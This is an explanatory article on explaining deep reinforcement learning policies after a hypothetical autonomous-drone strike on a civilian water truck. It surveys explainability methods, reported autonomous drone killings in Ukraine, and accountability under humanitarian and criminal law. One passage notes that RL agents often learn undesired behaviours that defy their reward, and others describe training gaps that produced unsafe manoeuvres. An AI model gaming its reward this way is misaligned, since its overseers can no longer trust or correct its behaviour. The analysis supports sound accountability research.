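# Explaining the decisions of deep reinforcement learning policies after a killing by an autonomous weapon

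## What is a deep reinforcement learning policy, and what would it mean to explain one of its decisions?

Deep reinforcement learning is a way of training a neural network to choose actions. A program tries out actions, usually in a simulator, and receives a score for the results. Training then adjusts the network to make actions that led to higher scores more likely. The result is a policy, a function that takes in what a machine observes and returns an action, or a probability for each action the machine could take. Engineers have trained such policies to play video games, steer cars and ships, and fly drones.

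Explainable reinforcement learning is the research field that tries to explain why such a policy acted as it did. *Explainability in Deep Reinforcement Learning, a Review into Current Methods and Applications* (Hickling, Zenati and colleagues, 2022) proposed that, after an accident, investigators could run explanation methods on the recorded data to find the fault. One of the paper's contributors worked at Dstl, the British government's defence laboratory. If a weapon controlled by a learned policy killed someone unlawfully, investigators would want to do the same, and their findings would have much more serious consequences.

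On 4 September 2026, a group of government experts meeting under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons adopted a characterisation of the lethal autonomous weapon system. It covers one or more weapons and technological components that operate together and can identify, select and engage a target, resulting in loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". The legal scholar Aurel Sari quotes and analyses the wording in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). The characterisation does not mention artificial intelligence, so a weapon can meet it without containing a neural network. The UN disarmament office (UNODA) also holds that AI is not a prerequisite for an autonomous weapon, according to European Security & Defence's *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2024). AI alone does not make a weapon autonomous either. UNODA's *Lethal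 Autonomous Weapon Systems* gives the example of a vision system that draws an operator's attention to objects but cannot respond to them itself.

### The truck case

The truck case is an invention. No such strike took place, and the numbers describe no real weapon.

A drone without a human operator is searching for missile launchers. Its sensors register engine heat, a launcher-like shape, and people nearby. Its policy uses these inputs to compute a probability of 0.70 for striking, 0.25 for continuing to search, and 0.05 for aborting. The drone strikes the vehicle, which was a civilian water truck.

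### The parts of a policy

Reinforcement learning divides time into steps. At step $t$ the world is in a state, $s_t$, meaning everything about the situation that affects what happens next, such as where the truck is, what its tank holds and who is walking past. The drone receives only an observation, the part of the state that its sensors detect. In the truck case, this is $o_t = (\text{engine heat, launcher-like shape, people nearby})$. The water in the tank is part of the state but not of the observation.

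The action $a_t$ comes from a fixed set, $\{\text{strike, search, abort}\}$. The policy $\pi$ uses the observation $o_t$ to assign each action a probability, such as $\pi(\text{strike} \mid o_t) = 0.70$. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) calls this kind of policy stochastic, and calls a policy deterministic if it fixes a single action for each state, $\pi(s) = a$.

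The 0.70 is the probability that the policy assigns to striking, given the sensor data, not the probability that the vehicle is a launcher. A policy could assign 0.70 to striking a vehicle that has only a one-in-five chance of being a launcher, if training had rewarded strikes on doubtful targets.

The reward, $r_{t+1} = R(s_t, a_t)$, is a number that the designers use during training to score the outcome of each step. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a robotics textbook, contrasts this immediate measure with value, which represents long-run performance, and notes that an effective agent chooses actions by value. The Q-value is the value of a single action, meaning the total future reward the agent expects if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ now and follows its policy afterwards.

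$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\, r_{t+1} + \gamma\, r_{t+2} + \gamma^2 r_{t+3} + \dots \mid s_t = s,\ a_t = a \,\right]$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 10 that arrives on the third step counts for $10 \times 0.9^2 = 8.1$.

Q-learning, one of the field's oldest algorithms, shows how experience turns into such numbers. After every step it corrects its estimate:

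$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\bigl[\, r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a) \,\bigr]$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the size of the correction, $s'$ is the state the agent reaches, and the maximum is the best Q-value available there. Suppose an action has a Q-value of 2 and earns no reward, but leads to a state whose best action has a Q-value of 10. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, the first action's Q-value rises to $2 + 0.1 \times (0 + 9 - 2) = 2.7$, because the update gives it credit for the value of the state it leads to. After a few million such updates, with a neural network in place of a table, the network's weights hold the sum of the corrections but no record of the episodes that caused them. *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) concludes that the "why" behind a decision gets lost as the policy settles, and that delayed rewards make this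 worse because an important action may earn no reward of its own.

Some algorithms learn Q-values and choose the action with the highest one. Others train the policy directly, and the network deployed in the drone may contain no Q-values and only map observations to action probabilities.

### Why a policy is harder to explain than an image classifier

Gajcin and Dusparic (2022), in *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, point out that image classifiers and deep reinforcement learning policies are opaque for the same reason: both use a neural network to turn many input features into one output. Researchers have therefore been able to apply explanation methods built for classifiers to policies. These methods explain one output in terms of one input, which is often too little for a policy.

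Gajcin and Dusparic illustrate the shortfall with a toy grid world in which an agent has to pick up a key and carry it to the lock of the same colour. Some squares are ice, which occasionally brings a large penalty. A user asks why the agent moved right. It would be true to answer that the agent had picked up the blue key some steps earlier, that the blue lock is to the right, and that the agent crosses the ice because its policy favours speed over safety. A map of which squares mattered to the network at that moment would convey little of this.

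The drone's situation is similar. Dazeley, Vamplew and Cruz (2021) observe in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Broad-XAI* that an agent visits a state only because of the action it took in the state before. Every earlier step on which the drone kept searching helped bring it over that road at that angle, and the angle affects whether a water tank looks like a launcher. A policy's actions therefore partly determine which images it receives, whereas a classifier's outputs do not.

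Memory also makes a policy's decisions harder to explain. Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a general form in which the agent keeps an internal state $z_t$ and the policy uses it to choose an action, $a_t = \pi(z_t)$. Each new observation updates that state: $z_{t+1} = SU(z_t, a_t, o_{t+1})$, where $SU$ is the state-update function. Textbooks often simplify this by treating the current observation as the whole state, as the truck case does when it conditions the 0.70 on $o_t$ alone. A drone with memory could observe the same heat, shape and people twice and strike only once, because it had seen something different a minute earlier.

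The strike may also have depended on chance. If the drone's software picks an action at random in proportion to the probabilities, three in ten encounters identical to this one would end without a strike, and a full answer to "why did it strike and not search?" has to include the random draw. If the software instead always takes the most likely action, every such encounter ends in a strike. An investigator cannot tell from the three probabilities which rule the software used.

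The deepest difference, to my mind a reader's natural stumbling block, concerns what the designers told the network.

Every image in a classifier's training set has a label, so an investigator can look up the right answer for pictures like the one in dispute. The drone's policy was trained without labels marking "strike" as right or wrong for any observation. Dazeley and colleagues describe this as the difference between getting the "right" answer and maximising a reward signal. The reward is also a poor guide to behaviour. In *BXRL*, Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026) describe agents that often learn undesired behaviours which seem to defy their reward structure.

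Knowing how a system was built is not enough to explain its decisions. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo surprised commentators with its 37th move in a game against the champion Lee Sedol. According to Dazeley and colleagues, the DeepMind researcher David Silver had no insight into the choice until he examined the program's calculations.

### What counts as an explanation

Some policies, which researchers call intrinsically interpretable, need no separate explanation because people can read them. Such a drone policy might be a small decision tree that checks whether the engine is hot, whether the shape matches a launcher and whether people are close. An investigator would follow the branch that applied to the truck. *TREX* (2026) defines post-hoc explanation as applying a separate method to interpret an agent that has finished training, typically an opaque network chosen for its performance.

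The difference matters a great deal when an explanation is used as evidence. Anyone who reads the tree is reading the policy that made the decision, whereas a post-hoc explanation comes from a second procedure, and someone has to show that this procedure tracks the network. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Milani, Topin and colleagues, 2022) notes that surrogates, the simpler models that researchers train to imitate a policy, are still approximations even when they agree well with the original. The argument for accepting this is that readable policies have often done worse at the task than the networks they would replace.

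An explanation is faithful if it reports what actually produced the decision, and plausible if it sounds right to the person who hears it. Milani and colleagues warn that systems that learn to explain from examples in which people supplied a reason for each action can produce fluent reasons with no grounding in the agent's decision process. If two drones both return 0.70 for the water truck, one because of its shape and the other almost entirely because of its heat, "It struck because it detected a launcher" would sound equally plausible for both. But it would be false for the second drone, which might also fire at a bus.

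"Why" is also ambiguous. *Beyond Temporal Proximity* (2026), a paper on assigning credit for an outcome to earlier events, adopts the social theorist Jon Elster's formula: "To explain a phenomenon is to cite an earlier event that caused it." A causal answer about the truck might be that the heat reading raised the strike probability and the software acted on it. But people who ask why a weapon killed someone often want a justification, a reason that would make the strike right, such as that the vehicle was a military target and the danger to people nearby was acceptable. The strike has causes even if no one finds them, but that justification is false because the truck was civilian.

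The technical literature uses "justify" more loosely. For Dazeley and colleagues, an explanation justifies an agent's behaviour when it cites the agent's current goal, as in "It struck because its goal was to destroy launchers." But this is still a causal claim about the machine, and a strike that serves the trained goal perfectly can be unlawful.

Researchers have not agreed on how to classify explanation methods. The most recent large survey, by Saulières, sorts more than 250 papers by what each method explains and how. A method may explain the whole policy, a particular sequence of interactions, or one action in one situation. The truck case first calls for an explanation of one action, although the sequence that led up to it may matter more.

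### Where the answer may lie

Suppose the vision system misclassified a cylindrical tank as a launch tube. "Launcher-like shape" is already an interpretation of the camera image, and the policy may have responded to it as its designers intended. An explanation of the 0.70 could then be faithful and still miss the fault, which lies in perception. Some networks map pixels directly to actions, with no separate vision stage. For those, investigators would struggle even to tell a perception error from a decision error.

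Suppose instead that the sensor readings were accurate. The engine was hot, the tank looked something like a launcher, and there were people close by. A policy that then gives striking a probability of 0.70, and taking another look only 0.25, weighs its inputs badly. That weighting came from training. Perhaps the simulator contained launchers and empty roads but no water trucks, or perhaps the reward penalized hitting the wrong vehicle only lightly. Milani and colleagues put methods that look for influential training experiences, or for the role of the reward, in a separate category from methods that examine the immediate input.

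People wrote the reward, chose the simulated scenarios, approved the weapon for use and sent it to a place where civilians drive trucks. Someone may also have specified what kind of target it should look for. *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), a draft from the UN expert group, stated that a weapon is not excluded from the category of autonomous weapons because a human operator set its target parameters. A human decision could therefore have shaped every strike made by a weapon that counts as autonomous under that draft. Analyzing the network alone would not reveal who made that decision or what they knew at the time.

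More than one of these answers can apply to the same strike. A reward that barely penalised mistakes, a simulator without water trucks and a misread camera image could all have contributed, and removing any one of them might have prevented the strike. The weapon may also consist of several machines. Sari's analysis for EJIL: Talk! describes networks in which one component captures the data that identifies a candidate target, another validates the target and another carries out the attack, with the roles changing as circumstances do. Investigators would have to find out which components took part in a strike before they could explain the decisions of any of the policies involved.

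## Do weapons in use today rely on such policies?

Engineers have flown fighter jets with policies trained by reinforcement learning, but nobody appears to have publicly attributed a killing to such a policy. Two reports from the war in Ukraine describe drones killing without an operator, but the technology in them is closer to object recognition. A drone like the one in the truck case, whose deep RL policy itself decides to strike, therefore remains hypothetical as far as the public record shows.

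Flying the machine, choosing a target and releasing a weapon are three different jobs, though accounts of military AI often blur them. In the truck case, the drone uses a single policy to choose the target and release the weapon. Real systems tend to separate these jobs, and deep RL has so far been used mainly for flying.

### Fighter jets

The use of deep RL is best documented in air combat. In 2019 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began the Air Combat Evolution (ACE) programme, which aimed to develop trusted, human-level autonomy using dogfighting as the test problem (DARPA, 2023). It started with a contest in simulation, the AlphaDogfight Trials, in which eight teams entered software agents to fly F-16s at close range. DeMay, White and colleagues (2022) describe in *AlphaDogfight Trials* how their laboratory at Johns Hopkins University built the arena and the practice opponents.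 The strongest opponents learned by self-play, in which each new version fought older copies of itself until it won often enough to join them.

On 20 August 2020 the winning agent, built by the Maryland company Heron Systems, beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0, according to Johns Hopkins APL, which hosted the contest. The Next Web's *An AI just embarrassed the US Air Force in a virtual dogfight* (2020) reported that Heron had used deep reinforcement learning.

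The runner-up, from Lockheed Martin, also used deep RL, and its developers published enough detail to establish what the networks controlled. Pope, Ide and colleagues (2021), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*, gave their agent four outputs: aileron, elevator, rudder and throttle, which it set 50 times per simulated second. It had no trigger. The simulator subtracted health from the opponent whenever the opponent was inside a narrow cone ahead of the agent's nose, between 500 and 3,000 feet away. At a distance of $d$ feet the damage per second was

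$$D = \frac{3000 - d}{2500}$$

so an opponent at 1,000 feet took damage at a rate of 0.8 per second, and one at 2,500 feet at a rate of 0.2. Pope and colleagues acknowledge that their agent was not truly taking shots.

It also did not have to identify anything, because the simulator supplied the opponent's position, velocity and attitude without sensor noise, and the only other aircraft was always an enemy. The contest therefore required neither of the tasks that go wrong in the truck case, which are identifying the vehicle and deciding whether to fire at it.

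The Lockheed agent would still have been awkward to explain. Three policies, each trained with a different reward, could fly the aircraft, and a fourth selected which of them had control at any moment. Explaining why the aircraft turned left would require explaining both the fourth policy's selection and how the selected policy moved the controls.

ACE then moved to a real aircraft, the X-62A, a modified F-16. In *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024), DARPA announced the first dogfights in the air between an F-16 flown by AI and one flown by a person. Kohler (2024) reported for the Air Force, in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, that the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. Safety pilots on board could disengage the AI but never had to during the dogfights. DARPA's programme manager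 declined to tell reporters who won, because the results are classified.

The training method is public in outline. Officials told reporters that the agents had taught themselves by running "billions" of simulations and receiving rewards, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*. Shield AI, one of the companies involved, confirms in *Autonomy for the World* that it used reinforcement learning along with other techniques. Neither account specifies the networks, but a policy that flies a jet from a continuous stream of flight data is almost certainly a neural network.

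Both accounts also describe training that left something out. The early simulations had no rule against overloading the airframe, so the agents had no reason to avoid manoeuvres that would break a real aircraft. Engineers had to add the limits before the live dogfights. Later, test pilots noticed in flight that Shield AI's agent closed in too aggressively for a gunshot. They suggested a rule of thumb that tied closing speed to distance, and the engineers built it into the training. Before that fix, the explanation for the agent's speed would have been simply that nothing in training had taught it to slow down.

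In July 2026 DARPA (2026) announced the newest flights, in which an AI agent flies a standard F-16 fitted with a conversion kit, under a programme called VENOM. A pilot stays in the cockpit and can switch between human and AI control. DARPA did not say how the agent was trained, but reinforcement learning is likely because the aircraft grew out of the ACE programme.

A successor programme, Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements (AIR), will use the VENOM aircraft to test agents in combat beyond visual range and with several aircraft at once. The programme's name is not evidence that it uses reinforcement learning. For an investigator, this would be a bigger change than a change of airframe. In a dogfight the opponent is in plain view, but beyond visual range an agent has to rely on sensor returns that may be incomplete or wrong, and it becomes much easier to attack the wrong aircraft. DARPA's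 outgoing programme manager, James Valpiani, said that "many hard questions remain" about how far anyone can trust combat AI under such conditions.

In a comparable European project, the German company Helsing and the Swedish manufacturer Saab announced in June 2025 that Helsing's Centaur agent had flown a Gripen E fighter in mock combat beyond visual range. Centaur manoeuvred the aircraft and cued the pilot to fire, so it came closer to the decision to shoot than the dogfighting agents had, but the pilot still controlled firing. The flights do not show whether deep RL produced Centaur.

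Academic work is further from deployment. *Integrating Simulation and Machine Learning for Autonomous Aerial Combat Agents* (2026) reports that agents rewarded as a team developed tactics that fighter pilots recognised from their own training. Its future work includes adding the probability of a kill to the reward. The next step toward deployment is testing on real hardware.

### Live missiles

All the examples so far involved mock combat. By mid-July 2026 an uncrewed American fighter had fired a live AMRAAM, a radar-guided air-to-air missile (Udinmwen, 2026, *USAF's Autonomous AI fighter drone just fired a 'real' AMRAAM air-to-air missile*). The aircraft belongs to a programme for uncrewed jets that fly alongside piloted ones. The Air Force expects to field more than a thousand of these uncrewed jets.

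This successful launch shows that the aircraft can release the weapon. It does not show who gave the order to fire, or whether engineers wrote the software's rules by hand or trained it by reward, because the missile would leave the rail in the same way. Even combined with the X-62A flights, the launch does not support the conclusion that a deep RL policy has fired a missile.

*Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) reports that under current US concepts of operation, a human makes the final decision to engage. The underlying Pentagon directive is looser. It requires that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and the article notes that the meaning of "appropriate" remains ambiguous. A person who approves each shot would clearly satisfy this wording, but a commander who approves a whole mission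 in advance might as well.

### The drone swarm near Bakhmut

The earlier of the two reported killings took place around mid-2024 and became public in June 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) relays an interview that the Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy gave to New Scientist. He said Ukrainian forces sent ten quadcopters to the front line near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar in "Terminator mode", which he described by saying, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead." According to him, the drones had no link to an operator, not even video, and attacked whatever their software selected.

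Human-piloted drones flew over the area later, and their operators concluded that the swarm had hit "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

The only source for the claim is Kokhanovskyy, who works in the drone business. Kyiv has not confirmed it and, as Small Wars Journal notes, is unlikely to, because Ukraine officially prohibits using AI in the final stage of an attack. Even if he is right about the mission, the death toll is an inference from what was on the ground afterwards, because nobody watched the strikes.

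Anyone who has to explain the strike on the truck would need to know what the software identified it as, and whether it would have attacked any vehicle. Kokhanovskyy's account includes neither. He said that everything the drone sees will be killed, which suggests a very broad target list but may be sales talk. No one will be able to settle these questions unless a drone kept a record that survived the explosion. The account gives few technical details and no training method, so the use of deep RL is unconfirmed.

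### The Molniya drone in Zaporizhzhia

The second case is much better documented. On 6 July 2026 a Molniya, a mass-produced Russian drone that resembles a model aeroplane, flew toward a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. It failed to clear an apartment building, hit its wall and exploded near people sheltering below, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) names the dead as Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48.

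The original report is Kramer's (2026) New York Times article, *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*. It draws on Ukrainian commanders, drone experts and the forensic team that examined wreckage from this strike and others in the city. They argue that no human was steering, based on several findings, none of which would be enough alone.

The drones carried cameras but no antennas. The one that killed the three people flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals, according to Meduza's *A fully autonomous Russian AI drone run by an Nvidia minicomputer* (2026). This rules out an ordinary pilot flying it by radio, but it could still have been a simpler drone that flies to fixed coordinates and explodes, a type that has been common in this war for years.

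The investigators also found a small computer, an Nvidia Jetson Orin, which costs a few hundred dollars and can run image recognition on board. Nvidia confirmed the model from photographs. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, called the module "the best proof" that Russia was experimenting with autonomous AI. But a computer that can recognise targets might be used for something else, such as navigation.

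The module's contents are stronger evidence than its presence. The Russians had not encrypted it, so the investigators could open the files. They found images of terrain, which the software could compare with the camera's view to stay on course. They also found readable code that showed which types of target the drone had learned to recognise and attack, including propane tanks. From these files, they inferred that operators had programmed the drone to fly to a particular petrol station and that the software was to find its own aiming point once the drone was close.

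It is not certain which drone each finding comes from. Ukrainian officials showed reporters two drones that had failed to explode, and Meduza points out that wreckage of the one that killed the three people does not appear in the Times article. Tom's Hardware reports unencrypted modules both from the fatal attack and from intact drones, whereas The Insider says the Nvidia computers were found in the wreckage of other drones. Drones of the same type, sent at the same city in the same weeks, probably ran similar software, but a defence lawyer would still want to know which drone's code the investigators had read. The forensic findings also come from officials of a country at war with the accused side, although Nvidia has independently confirmed the hardware.

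If the findings are all correct, they establish which category of target people chose before launch. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously*, writes that the operators "selected a target category, not a victim". The courts would have to decide how much that matters to criminal intent. The investigators established this choice by reading files, without any method for explaining neural networks.

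They did not establish why the drone, whose target list includes propane tanks, flew into the wall of an apartment building. The software may have locked onto a tank and steered straight at it, with no means of avoiding the building in between. The terrain matching may have drifted, leaving the drone lower or further to one side than its software calculated. Wind or a damaged control surface could also have pushed it off course. The drone may not even have recognised a target before it crashed, in which case target recognition played no role in the deaths. The list of target types in the code is not enough to tell which explanation is right. Camera images and steering commands from the last few seconds might be, but the published accounts do not mention any.

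So the claim that "the AI chose to kill three civilians" goes beyond the evidence. Nothing in the forensic findings suggests that the software selected those people or even detected them.

Deep RL does not appear in the published findings either. Kramer explains that developers can train such systems on thousands of images to recognise categories such as "military truck" or "person", and *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026) refers to object-recognition software. Such a network outputs something like "propane tank, upper left of the frame", and conventional guidance code can steer the drone. If the Molniya works this way, it has no reward or Q-values to examine, and explanation methods built for image classifiers would fit it better than those built for policies.

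In Kramer's article, Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, described the weapon as "a preprogrammed tool trained in virtual reality to track specific objects". The phrase "track specific objects" fits recognition software better than a policy trained by reinforcement learning. "Virtual reality" might suggest reinforcement learning in a simulator, but developers also use simulators to generate artificial pictures for training recognition software.

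The lack of any public attribution to deep RL is fairly weak evidence that no such policy has killed anyone. Outsiders know how the AlphaDogfight agents learned because the developers wanted to publish. The makers of the Bakhmut and Zaporizhzhia drones did not, and the Molniya's target list became public only because someone had left a computer unencrypted.

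## What would an investigator or a court need to know?

The facts that matter about a strike depend on who is being held to account. A prosecutor has to prove what a particular person knew, while a claim against a state can succeed without naming an individual. For most routes to accountability, the first question is whether the strike broke the rules on targeting.

### The rules on targeting

International humanitarian law (IHL), which governs how wars are fought, has three main rules that bear on the water truck, all set out in *Additional Protocol I of 1977*, a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The rule of distinction (article 48) requires the parties to a conflict to distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and to direct operations only against military objectives. The rule of proportionality (article 51) prohibits attacks that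 may be expected to cause civilian harm "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The rule of precautions (article 57) requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target and to choose weapons and methods that minimise civilian harm. Some states have not ratified the protocol, but Diakonia's *IHL principle of precautions in attack* notes that the duty of precautions is also part of customary law, which binds those states too.

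An object is a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action and its destruction offers a definite military advantage at the time. A missile launcher easily meets this test and a truck supplying soldiers might, but a truck taking water to a village does not.

To decide whether anyone broke these rules, an investigator has to reconstruct what the people behind the attack knew and what they could have found out. Knowing that the truck was civilian is not enough. Kwik and Van Engers (2021), in *Algorithmic fog of war*, point out that the rules use phrases like "may be expected", so they depend on what people could expect beforehand. On their reading, IHL does not penalise a party that acted reasonably and in good faith but was mistaken or unlucky.

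Under the protocol, an attacker who doubts whether a person is a civilian must also treat that person as one, which would protect the people near the truck. The rule for objects is narrower. It covers things normally dedicated to civilian purposes, such as houses and schools, when the attacker doubts whether the enemy is using them. The doubt about the truck was over what it was, and the rule does not clearly cover that. The policy's 0.70 does not measure that doubt, and the network may contain no estimate of how likely the vehicle was to be a launcher.

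Article 54 protects drinking water supplies only from attacks whose specific purpose is to deny people the water, and nobody sent the drone out for that purpose.

The duty to verify is more promising. The policy could have continued searching, which would have given the drone another look at the truck. If another look was feasible, the attack may well have breached article 57. But the article applies to people who "plan or decide upon an attack", and the last human decision came at launch, before the truck appeared. Article 57 also requires the attacker to cancel an attack if "it becomes apparent" that the target is not military, but nobody was watching, so this could not become apparent to anyone. An investigator would have to ask what precautions the people who launched the drone had taken beforehand, such as requiring it to circle a vehicle before firing.

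They would also have had to deal with proportionality in advance, because they could not know how many people would be standing near a vehicle. *Explainable AI and the Legality of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Salmanowitz, 2018) describes a proposal for operators to set limits before the mission on acceptable civilian harm for each kind of military objective. If the drone had such a limit, an investigator would want to know what it was. If it had none, the investigator would have to find out whether the presence of people nearby made the policy less likely to strike.

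The weapon itself may also be unlawful. Article 51 prohibits attacks with weapons that cannot be directed at a specific military objective. Kwik and Van Engers cite the M-87 Orkan, a rocket that the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia regarded as indiscriminate because its users could not aim it at particular targets in Zagreb. One bad strike would not be enough to show that a weapon is indiscriminate, since lawyers judge it by its overall performance. Bo (2025), in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, finds wide disagreement about the error rate that would make an autonomous weapon indiscriminate.

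### The duty to investigate

States must act on violations of IHL by their own forces. Kwik and Van Engers divide this duty into suppression and repression. Suppression means everything a state does to prevent a violation or its repetition, including investigating incidents, disciplining soldiers and changing instructions. Repression means criminal trials for grave breaches, the most serious violations.

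To suppress violations, the state must find the cause of the strike even if nobody is to blame. If the drone mistook a water tank for a launch tube, every other drone running the same software could make that mistake the next day, and the state would have to correct or withdraw them. If an enemy decoy caused the error, other commanders would need a warning. An investigator may have little evidence, because some weapons destroy themselves when they hit the target.

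During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a Patriot air-defence system shot down two friendly aircraft. According to Kwik and Van Engers, a main contributing factor was that the designers had paid too little attention to finding the system's weaknesses, so the operators did not know about failures they could have guarded against.

In 2019, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and the Geneva Academy published guidelines on investigating violations of international humanitarian law (IHL). They cover the recording of military operations and distinguish criminal investigations from administrative ones. An administrative investigation of the truck strike could look for a flaw in training or procurement without having to prove any individual's guilt.

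### A war crime by the person who launched the drone

The Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court (ICC), gives the court jurisdiction over people, so neither a drone nor a state can be a defendant. Three war crimes in the statute could apply in the truck case: intentionally directing attacks against civilians, intentionally directing them against civilian objects, and intentionally launching an attack "in the knowledge" that it will cause clearly excessive civilian harm.

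Each of these three crimes is harder to prove than a breach of the targeting rules. Under the protocol, an attack is disproportionate if it "may be expected" to cause excessive harm, whereas the crime requires knowledge that it "will" do so, and the harm must be "clearly" excessive. All three crimes are on the statute's list for international armed conflicts. Its list for civil wars includes attacks on civilians but no general crime of attacking civilian objects and no crime of disproportionate attack.

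Article 30 of the Rome Statute sets the default mental element, the state of mind a prosecutor must prove. The accused must have acted with intent and knowledge. For a consequence such as a death, this means the accused meant to cause it or was aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events".

Lawyers have disputed whether these words cover people who knowingly take a risk. Common-law systems call this recklessness, and civil-law systems have a similar concept, *dolus eventualis*, in which a person foresees a possible harm and accepts it. According to Greipl's *Data-driven Learning Systems and the Commission of International Crimes* (2023), ICC judges accepted *dolus eventualis* in 2007 in the case of the Congolese militia leader Thomas Lubanga. Two years later, in the case of the Congolese politician Jean-Pierre Bemba, another panel rejected it and required "virtual certainty".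 The stricter reading is now the leading view at the court. Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) reports that the court reaffirmed it in the Katanga case.

Other courts may apply a lower standard. The grave breaches in Additional Protocol I require that the accused acted "wilfully", and the Yugoslavia tribunal read that word to include recklessness in its 2003 judgment against the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić. Greipl notes that national definitions of the mental element also differ. The same evidence about the drone could therefore support a conviction in one court and an acquittal in another.

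Some invented numbers show how much depends on the standard. Suppose that tests had shown the policy striking 2 of every 100 water trucks it encountered, and that the drone would encounter 50 of them in a day. If the encounters are independent, the probability of at least one strike on a water truck that day is

$$1 - 0.98^{50} \approx 0.64$$

A commander who had read the test report would know that such a strike was more likely than not. Using the weapon anyway could be reckless, but the likelihood is well short of virtual certainty. Over 30 days and 1,500 encounters, at least one strike becomes practically certain, even though the risk to any particular truck is 2 in 100. A court would have to decide whether the relevant consequence was the destruction of this truck or of any truck during the month. It would have no precedent because, as Bo wrote in 2025, nobody had yet prosecuted a war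 crime committed with an autonomous weapon.

Even if the commander was nearly certain about the month, that might not be enough for the crimes of attacking civilians or civilian objects. Bo reads these crimes as requiring direct intent, and the commander intended the drone to attack launchers.

A mistake of fact is a defence under article 32 if it means that the accused lacked the required mental element. A pilot who bombs a water truck, honestly believing it is a launcher, has made such a mistake. The person who launched the drone never saw the truck and so had no belief about it, but still lacked the required intent.

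The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller, to whom Bo replies, argues that this outcome is not new. A soldier who attacks a vehicle genuinely believing it to be an enemy tank is not a criminal either, so Heller thinks autonomous weapons are a concern only if they leave more deaths unpunished than human soldiers do. Bo accepts that the existing gap is real but denies that it is inevitable. Bo argues that people call a failure a "mistake" when several of them contributed to it and each can blame someone else's part of the process. Heller's comparison is persuasive for an isolated error, but less so if the drone's makers had seen the same error many times in testing, because someone had then chosen to accept it.

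Opaque software matters much less if the person who launched the drone wanted it to hit civilians. Greipl reports that most scholars think someone who means to cause a result has the necessary intent even if success is unlikely. Greipl also considers a soldier who sends a weapon to kill one wounded enemy and sees it kill another. The soldier did not accurately anticipate what the weapon would do, which raises the question of how much of what happened he had to foresee. On the strict reading of article 30, someone who does not want the result but knows it will follow must arguably foresee the essential steps that lead to it, though not every detail.

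A person might also be guilty for failing to stop the drone. The Asser Institute's *Failures to stop autonomous weapon systems as a war crime* describes an article by Bo on this question, with the example of a weapon set to attack tanks that targets a bus full of civilians. According to Opinio Juris' *Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022), a crime can seemingly be committed by omission only if it requires a result. The Rome Statute's attack crimes prohibit the conduct itself, while the protocol's require death or serious injury. A prosecutor might therefore do better with the protocol's version, if somebody had the means to abort the strike and the legal system treats omissions like acts.

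### Command responsibility

Military commanders can be guilty of crimes their forces commit. Under article 28 of the Rome Statute, a prosecutor must show that the forces were under the commander's effective control, that the commander knew or should have known about the crimes, and that he failed to take reasonable measures to prevent or punish them or to refer them for investigation. The crimes must also have resulted from his failure to exercise proper control.

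"Should have known" is a much lower standard than virtual certainty. An unread test report could be enough, if a competent commander would have read it. For civilian superiors, the prosecutor must show that they knew of the crimes or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated them.

Article 28 makes commanders responsible for crimes, so somebody must have committed one. The blog Rethinking SLIC explains that a machine cannot have a guilty mind, so a court may find that there was no underlying crime. Article 28's lower standard applies only to the commander, so it does not supply the missing crime. If everyone below the commander honestly expected the drone to attack launchers, article 28 does not apply, however careless the commander was.

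Command responsibility could apply if a human subordinate was guilty of a crime. Suppose that a drone team knew its weapon would almost certainly hit civilian trucks, wanted the strikes to happen, and launched it. Their commander could be liable if he should have known about this and did nothing. A court would then need evidence of what the team and the commander told each other. An analysis of the network could show at most that any warnings the team gave him were accurate.

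### State responsibility

Convicting or acquitting individuals does not settle whether their state is responsible. Article 25 of the Rome Statute expressly leaves the responsibility of states unaffected. To hold a state responsible, a claimant has to show that the conduct is attributable to the state and breached one of the state's international obligations. There is no general requirement to prove a guilty mind.

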